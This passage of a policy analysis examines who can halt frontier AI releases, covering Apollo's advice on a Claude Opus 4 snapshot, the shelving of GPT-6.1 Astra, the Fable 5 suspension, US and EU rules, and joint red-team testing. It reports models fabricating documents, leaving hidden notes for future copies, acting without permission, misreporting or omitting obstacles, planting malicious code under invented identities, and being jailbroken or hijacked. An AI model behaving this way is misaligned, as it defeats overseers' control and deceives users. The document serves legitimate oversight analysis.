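| Unsafe models released | 20 | about 12 | about 29 |
| Safe models held back | 95 | about 43 | about 24 |

With few overrides, the joint test is better on every row. With many, it releases about nine more unsafe models than the independent test but holds back about 71 fewer safe ones. The independent test is then the better choice only if releasing an unsafe model is more than about eight times as bad as holding back a safe one. That is easy to believe if "unsafe" means the model could help someone cause mass deaths, but less obvious if it means the model sometimes exaggerates how much work it has done.

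The independent test flags 125 models in this example, and 95 of those are safe. Because unsafe models are rare, even a reasonably good test flags mostly safe ones. Under a binding rule, a developer that complained its model had been wrongly flagged would be right about three times in four. This is a strong reason to let developers answer an adverse result before it becomes final.

The assumption that overrides fall equally on correct and mistaken findings may be unfair to developers. A well-informed and honest developer would mostly override the mistaken ones, and the joint test would then perform better than the table indicates. A developer under commercial pressure might instead override the findings that were most expensive to fix, which could easily be the correct ones.

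Nobody knows the real value of *b*. The Belfer Center found that 154 of 179 findings of significant risk, or 86%, had no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. This figure isn't an estimate of *b*, because a company can fix a problem without announcing it or crediting the people who found it, and the sample wasn't limited to joint tests before release. But since so few responses are public, developers can't easily show that *b* is below 29%.

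### Claude Opus 4

Outside evaluators rarely advise a developer against deploying a model, at least in public. Apollo Research did so in 2025, after Anthropic contracted it to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo reported that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe in this way, but still advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

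Anthropic replied that its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. It blamed the results largely on a flaw that made the snapshot too ready to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a task. Anthropic hadn't yet fixed this flaw when Apollo ran its tests, most of which used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic then changed the training in several ways, including restoring a dataset it had accidentally left out, and released the final model in May 2025. It had no results from Apollo's tests on that version, so it relied on its own automated audits of similar scenarios and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

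In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one reader called it "a strange choice" for Anthropic not to hire Apollo again to test the final version. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* argued that a second outside assessment would have been almost as valuable as the first, because Anthropic might have attributed subtler problems to the flaw it already knew about. The post also acknowledged that the release was quite unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

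The model Anthropic released was different from the one Apollo had advised it not to release. It is unclear whether Apollo's advice changed anything, since Anthropic had found the main problem itself. Without a release rule, Apollo's finding created no duty to retest, so Anthropic alone judged whether its fix had worked. The public knew about the advice only because Anthropic published it in the system card. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently been criticized for publishing such reports late or not at all.

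### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra without an outsider telling it to. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. In OpenAI's tests, it sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, used external tools unsafely, and misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had also improved, as it was less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release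 over safety concerns*.

A developer's own tests can therefore be enough to stop a release, even of a flagship product on the eve of the company's annual developer conference. How far this generalises is less clear. OpenAI was under unusual pressure after a summer of security incidents, and its chief executive had just backed calls for the industry to slow down, so it had more to lose from another bad release than it would in a quiet year. Outsiders are also more likely to hear about launches that a developer cancels than about launches that go ahead despite bad internal results.

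OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later shows why it matters who controls the standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception", which concerns how the model reports obstacles in its work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's summary that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Poor reporting to users was one of the two faults that Jain had named in GPT-6.1. The new model may well be much better than the one OpenAI shelved, and the fault may be milder. But the press reports didn't identify the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 had done badly on, so outsiders reading them couldn't tell whether GPT-6.2 had met the same standard or OpenAI had lowered it.

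## Who can stop a release under current laws and agreements

OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but a government can also take a model off the market. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 three days after launching it. The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners, rather than any rule about testing models before release.

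As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires frontier models to pass an outside test before release. The table lists the main rules and agreements in force.

| Rule or agreement | Who tests | Is testing compulsory? | After an adverse result | Who else can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Government agencies, for cyber capabilities only | No | The order sets no consequence | Nobody, under the order |
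| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Nobody in particular; the government can act on any evidence | No | Commerce can bar foreigners from using the model | Commerce Department, in effect |
| White House Accord | An external auditor or evaluator | No | Nothing legally binding | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly the developer | The developer must publish its safety framework and follow it | Fines for breaking the law's duties | Nobody |
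| EU AI Act | The developer; the Commission can also evaluate | Yes, for the most powerful models, but the developer can do it | Commission can demand fixes or restrict sales | European Commission, within the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Only for developers that sign | The developer judges whether the risk is acceptable | Nobody, under the Code |

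### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order requires several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

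The order also tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and help the government choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before those partners do, so the public launch may come much later. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

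The order doesn't specify what should happen if a model does alarmingly well on the benchmark. Being "covered" only means that the government would like to see the model early. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

Under one clause of the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This gives developers limited protection, because the clause applies only to that section and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so a developer that thought the voluntary framework had become compulsory would need some other legal basis for a lawsuit.

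Developers may still find it hard to refuse to take part. In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm warned them that staying out could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. The benchmark is classified, so independent experts can't check it for mistakes. The article proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

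The administration finished the framework at the start of August. A White House official confirmed this to reporters but did not say what it contained, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell what the agencies would do after a bad result, or whether a developer could challenge it.

The White House Accord of 29 September, in which six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, is also voluntary. A company that released a model against its auditor's advice might embarrass itself, but the Accord gives nobody the legal power to stop the release.

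### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The US government and UK AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

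Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

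The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the technique exposed only routine defensive work. The company reports that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but Amazon or the government could check it because the other models are widely available.

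The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A senior official told FOX Business that the company had been reckless and hadn't taken the government's concerns seriously. Someone close to Anthropic replied that the first call from officials contained no details, just a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes. Both sources are anonymous and have a side to defend. Several sources also told FOX Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for the new executive order. If so, officials were treating a voluntary order as a test that a company could fail.

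Anthropic negotiated the models' return. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

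As Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could bring back a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments included working with the government on protocols for future models, so an agreement about one jailbreak also gave the government some influence over later releases.

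The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls of this kind. The government took this severe step without publishing a threshold for it. Anthropic pointed out that no developer can currently make a model immune to every jailbreak, so a rule against models with narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all releases. The government presumably didn't intend such a rule, but it hadn't said what rule it was applying, so other developers couldn't tell whether their own models would break it.

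### GPT-5.6 and informal approval

Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI shared the names of its intended customers and the government responded. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that officials had requested the limited launch, and that this kind of access process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

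OpenAI says it could have refused the government's request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said Washington had warned the company not to release the model without approval. OpenAI had also just seen its main competitor lose its best products overnight. A request from the same government must have been hard to refuse, even if nobody made an explicit threat.

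Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared a full launch of GPT-5.6 in early July, after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. The delay lasted about two weeks in total. OpenAI formally decided when to release the model and to whom, but it exercised little of that authority because it waited for clearance before launching.

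Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the emerging system a "backdoor licensing regime" (quoted in Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). A formal licensing system would tell companies what they had to do to get a licence, and would probably let them appeal a refusal. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the informal system did neither.

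### State laws

US state laws on frontier AI mostly govern what developers must disclose. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved, though a developer could comply by reporting that it used none. The state can seek fines from a developer that breaks its own framework, but the law gives no official the power to approve or block a release.

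In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policies, while waiting may expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Companies choose their own safety practices because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. They acknowledge that California still needs a stronger system of outside evaluation.

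California's SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315. In California, SB 813 contains an optional scheme for independent verifiers, and AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors.

Checking whether a developer complies with such laws is different from testing whether a model is safe to release. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run three cyber tests before each launch. If the framework doesn't say what to do about terrible results, an auditor could give the developer a clean report for running all three tests, even if the results were terrible. Another developer might fail its audit for skipping a test on a harmless model. Audits can make a developer's promises more credible, but they can only affect a release if those promises include conditions for holding a model back and the auditor checks those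 conditions before the launch.

### The European Union

The EU has the clearest legal power over frontier models, though officials would normally use it after a release. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks they find. Developers can do this testing themselves and don't need the European Commission's approval to launch.

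Most large developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025 to help them show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter goes further than the Act on outside testing, because it requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to their own testing.

A developer can skip the outside evaluators if its new model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early enough, for instance with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found no one qualified. The first exception saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates, but the developer makes the initial judgement that two models are similar. The second could matter a lot because few organisations can test a frontier model, and it means a developer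 benefits when its search fails.

The Code contains something close to a release rule. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable under criteria set in advance. But each developer writes its own criteria and decides whether its model meets them. Outside evaluators supply some of the evidence but have no power to decide.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. If the developer's information is inadequate or there are signs of a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

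These powers come closer to the independent structure than anything in American law, because the developer doesn't choose the Commission and can't ignore it. But they wouldn't reliably stop a dangerous release, since the Commission would usually finish its evaluation afterward. An order to withdraw a model would also apply only within the EU.

### Bills before Congress

American lawmakers have proposed several ways to give the government explicit power over releases, but none had become law by early December 2026. The American AI Security Act comes closest to making a release test compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 November.

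The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change. They would also have to provide information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological risks. Developers could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

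If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from indefinite delays, but the NSA would need enough staff to test every covered model on time. If many launches fell in the same month, several models could be released without a complete review. The bill also relies on the NSA's recommendations, so the agency would have a lot of discretion over what a developer must do.

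The FRONTIER Act, proposed by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require developers to arrange independent audits, keep assessing their models and report incidents. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Including internal use is sensible, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. But the threshold is high, and most of the results that worry evaluators, such as Astra's attacks in UK AISI's simulation, would probably fall well below it.

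Anthropic's draft bill has a similarly narrow trigger, described earlier, but gives developers more procedural protection. Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Only the department could then seek to halt the model, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend the model. If this also applied to export controls, the government couldn't repeat its action against Fable without convincing a judge. That would benefit any developer, and Anthropic in particular.

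The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down a system after certain serious incidents, but it wouldn't govern releases. Companies that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model.

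Senate negotiators have worked on a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. None of the state laws described above lets a state veto a release, so overriding them wouldn't remove such a power, but it could reduce what developers have to tell the public.

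Disagreement over state laws is also holding up the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has been rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and will take control in January, when any bill that hasn't passed must start again. Trump would still have to sign whatever they passed, unless they found enough Republican votes to override his veto.

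### The argument over compulsory testing

In the same week as the June executive order, OpenAI proposed that CAISI should assess the most capable models before release. The assessment would be compulsory, but regulators couldn't approve or block a launch, according to longform.social. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted a civilian agency in charge, whereas the White House had chosen the NSA. In September, OpenAI again asked Congress for mandatory rules, this time including "pre-deployment evaluation gates", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. These gates sound like tests that a model has to pass, which would go further than the June proposal.

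Testing without a veto would still prevent a developer from avoiding scrutiny by declining an invitation, or from later claiming that nobody had warned it. But the distinction between assessing a model and approving it is less clear in the United States, because the Commerce Department has already used export controls against a model. An agency that saw an alarming result could pass it to Commerce, which could then restrict the model under existing law. OpenAI's proposal doesn't mention this power, but it would give the government better information for using it.

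The Trump administration has refused to make testing compulsory. The June order criticises "overly burdensome regulation" and presents its framework as cooperation with industry. On his first day in office, Trump had rescinded a Biden-era requirement that companies submit safety tests to the government. His officials then intervened in two major launches in one month, so they seem to object more to a formal obligation than to government involvement.

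Gottheimer thinks voluntary testing isn't enough when national security is at stake. He also doubts that private evaluators could replace the government, because they lack the capacity and the security clearances. Clearances matter most for cyber and weapons tests, and less for tests of deception or unreliable reporting, which don't usually need secret information.

The most worrying objection is that a government could use its power over releases to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic had good reason to fear this, because in February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation the company is challenging in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some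 observers saw the Fable order as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who later joined OpenAI, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

The evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is suggestive but not very strong. Amazon's researchers, not the White House, found the jailbreak. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards. It also slowed down OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the Pentagon. However, it sent OpenAI a request before its launch but ordered Anthropic to act after the model was already out. The timing of Amazon's discovery or Anthropic's bad relationship with the government might explain the difference.

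A law would make this kind of abuse easier if it gave an agency a broad veto with secret criteria. Ball has argued that classified tests could turn a voluntary system into compulsory licensing, and that mostly unclassified testing by CAISI would avoid this, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises a different danger, that companies might capture the process so that only a few models could get through.

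But the lack of a licensing law didn't protect Anthropic. The government used a different power, and the company spent three weeks negotiating, whereas a statute might have given it a hearing. Anthropic still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". If officials will intervene anyway, a law with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would probably restrain them more than the present arrangement does. The argument is weaker if a future administration would otherwise leave developers alone, because the law would then give officials a power they weren't already using.

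Any American rule would also have a limited effect on models from elsewhere. Isaac Harris, who runs the nonprofit Frontier Security Institute, told Reuters it was unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards. In Anthropic's tests after the suspension, Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities that had led the government to act against Fable.

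## Joint testing by evaluators, developers and buyers

CAISI and UK AISI test models by agreement with developers, and much of their output is a list of flaws for the developer to fix. The best public record of this work comes from 2025, when both institutes tried to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards.

### How a joint test works

The institute and the developer start by agreeing what to test. In May 2025 UK AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), this work continued through the launches of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. CAISI had the narrower task of finding security flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

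The developer then supplies versions of the model with some protections removed. OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and switched off some protections so that the testers could attack the others separately. It also stopped its systems from banning the testers' accounts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. Testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then adapt it to better protected ones.

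Removing safeguards makes a test more informative but also more dangerous. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI ran cyber tests with the developers' cyber safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately left on. The models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. The institute hadn't told the models to stay off the internet, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers weren't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

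Developers also give testers information that real attackers don't have. Anthropic gave the institutes descriptions of how its safeguards worked, a record of known vulnerabilities, and its detailed rules on what its models should refuse. Testers could also see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave each attempt, so they could tell when a failed attack had nearly succeeded. OpenAI let UK AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. It pointed out that some of the resulting discoveries would be much harder for attackers to make without this help.

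Developers and evaluators talk often during the tests. OpenAI and UK AISI met roughly once a week, and Anthropic kept in daily contact with its testers during critical phases. UK AISI's work for OpenAI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. Its staff then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have used it to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged in to. Finding this attack took expertise in both conventional software security and AI, which is a good reason to bring in outsiders even when the developer has strong testers of its own.

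OpenAI fixed the two flaws within one business day of CAISI's report. UK AISI's findings led to more complex repairs. OpenAI changed its product, enforced its policies differently and retrained some classifiers, but it didn't publish how long each change took. Anthropic gave no repair times. It patched some weaknesses directly, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to resist the whole class of attack, which presumably took much longer than a day.

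The testers then attack the repaired system. UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle from May until GPT-5's release in August. By the end, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing one required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. This finding is more useful than a simple pass because it shows how much work an attack takes and which safeguard is likely to stop it.

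The one-day repair has limited relevance to release decisions. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system was built, and attacked the product only after OpenAI had released it, so customers were using it while the flaws were present. Developers can often patch software in a day, but a problem that requires retraining the model would realistically take longer to fix.

Almost all of these details come from the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirm that the work took place, but refer readers to the companies' posts for the specifics. The companies had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success, but they disclosed serious flaws they could have kept quiet about, so their accounts of what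 the testers found are probably reliable. Outsiders know much less about any flaws that the testers found and the companies didn't fix.

### Agreements that developers can leave

CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024) reports that these agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the earlier partners had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where staff from other agencies can take part.

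The more than 40 evaluations CAISI had completed by then show that it can test many models. But NIST didn't say how many took place before a release, or how many led a developer to change something, so it's hard to tell how much difference they made. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, which means its job includes helping the companies it evaluates.

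A developer can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time, or withhold a particular model from testing. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic hadn't let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's claims that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access.

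Anthropic hadn't publicly explained the decision when these reports came out. UK AISI had reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions only weeks earlier, as Ticong (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. It would be worrying if Anthropic had cut off an evaluator because of an embarrassing result, but there are other plausible explanations. Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after that incident to improve their security. British officials also suspected that American AI companies were becoming more protectionist, in line with the Trump administration. Whatever the reason, UK AISI had no way to insist on a test.

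### When developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published their results on the same day in August. They used public interfaces, but each company relaxed some of its external filters to keep them from interfering with the tests. The aim was to find out what harmful things the models might try to do in difficult simulated situations, not to estimate how often such situations would arise.

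Anthropic's researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes their main tool, a version of Claude that invented scenarios and played the user in thousands of conversations with the models. Another copy of Claude scored the results, usually without being told which model it was judging. The researchers also used hand-built scenarios and tested whether a model could complete a harmful side task without a monitor detecting it.

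They found no model from either company to be egregiously misaligned. The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including those for advice on making bombs and planning attacks, when their standing instructions encouraged cooperation. A direct request was often enough to get their help. Every model except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. In some conversations, models first questioned a simulated user's apparent delusions but later encouraged them.

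OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The Claude models were slightly better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made more false statements. On tests of scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour.

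These results show little sign that either company tried to make its competitor look bad. Anthropic rated two of OpenAI's models as highly as its own, and OpenAI reported a test on which Claude did best. The companies exchanged results before publishing them, which reduced misunderstandings and may have encouraged restraint, since each knew its own models would be the subject of the other's report.

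Unfamiliarity with the other company's models seems to have caused more trouble than rivalry. Anthropic had built its testing tools for Claude, and in some tests it didn't use OpenAI's standard method for letting models call software tools. This almost certainly caused the clear tool errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also couldn't see the models' private reasoning or preserve it between turns of a conversation. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's in the test of hidden sabotage, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the gap to these technical problems, which may have made OpenAI's models look safer than they were.

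OpenAI's tests had a similar weakness. In the test where Claude did best, OpenAI replayed conversations that its testers had designed to exploit particular OpenAI models. Claude may have had different weaknesses that these conversations didn't test. Both companies warned against treating the results as a precise ranking.

Every model in the exercise was already public, so it doesn't show that competitors could test each other's models before release. A developer would have good commercial reasons not to give a rival an unprotected prototype and a list of its known flaws. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing because each one took so much coordination. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to run would scale better. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but wanted more standardised tools, and suggested that institutes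 such as CAISI and UK AISI could help provide them.

### What buyers add

A buyer has tasks, data and computer systems that neither the developer nor a specialist evaluator can easily copy. It can also refuse to buy a model that does badly. But early access for buyers doesn't always involve testing, as the following cases show.

| Case | Who had access | What they did | Did they test the model itself? |
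|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | Used the model to find flaws in their own software | Mostly not, although their results revealed some of its abilities |
| June 2026 executive order | "Trusted partners" chosen by the government and the developer | Get the model early, after the government | No, government agencies do the testing |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot | 17 organisations deploying AI | Worked with outside firms to test their applications | No, the firms tested products built on models |
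| Harvey and GPT-6 Astra | One legal software company | Tried the model on legal work | Yes, for usefulness |
| Amazon and Claude Fable 5 | A large technology company that also sells access to Claude | Looked for ways around the safeguards | Yes, but after release |

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the largest of these programmes. In April 2026, the company judged that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million in free usage. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it invited about 150 more organisations in June, including many that run critical infrastructure, provided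 they met its security requirements. In October it moved the members into a permanent programme with several levels of access.

The partners used Mythos Preview to secure their own code before attackers could get a similar model. In a May update on the project, Anthropic reported that they had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, found 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers.

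These results are useful evidence of what the model can do on real systems, which a simulated test may miss. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would be safe to release, because the partners weren't trying to bypass its safeguards or checking whether it would misbehave. Anthropic's update distinguished the partners from external testers such as UK AISI, which found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

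The executive order's trusted partners are in a similar position. They could report problems they come across, but the government carries out the order's formal testing. A developer can truthfully claim that dozens of organisations used a model before its public release even if none of them tested its safeguards.

Singapore's pilot did include systematic testing, but only of applications. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes how the foundation, a government-owned nonprofit, and its parent agency matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI with 16 specialist testing firms in 2025. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve were for the organisations' own staff, and 12 kept a human involved in the work. The foundation required an outside tester and a product that was live or intended to go live, and it excluded tests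 of the underlying model alone.

The participants rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check whether products for outside users produced harmful content. Most needed new test data that reflected their own work. Some also tested the intermediate steps of an application, because a wrong answer might come from the database or software around the model. Participants most often scored answers through human review or by using another AI model as a judge. Using an AI judge was cheaper at scale, but participants found that people had to check it carefully.

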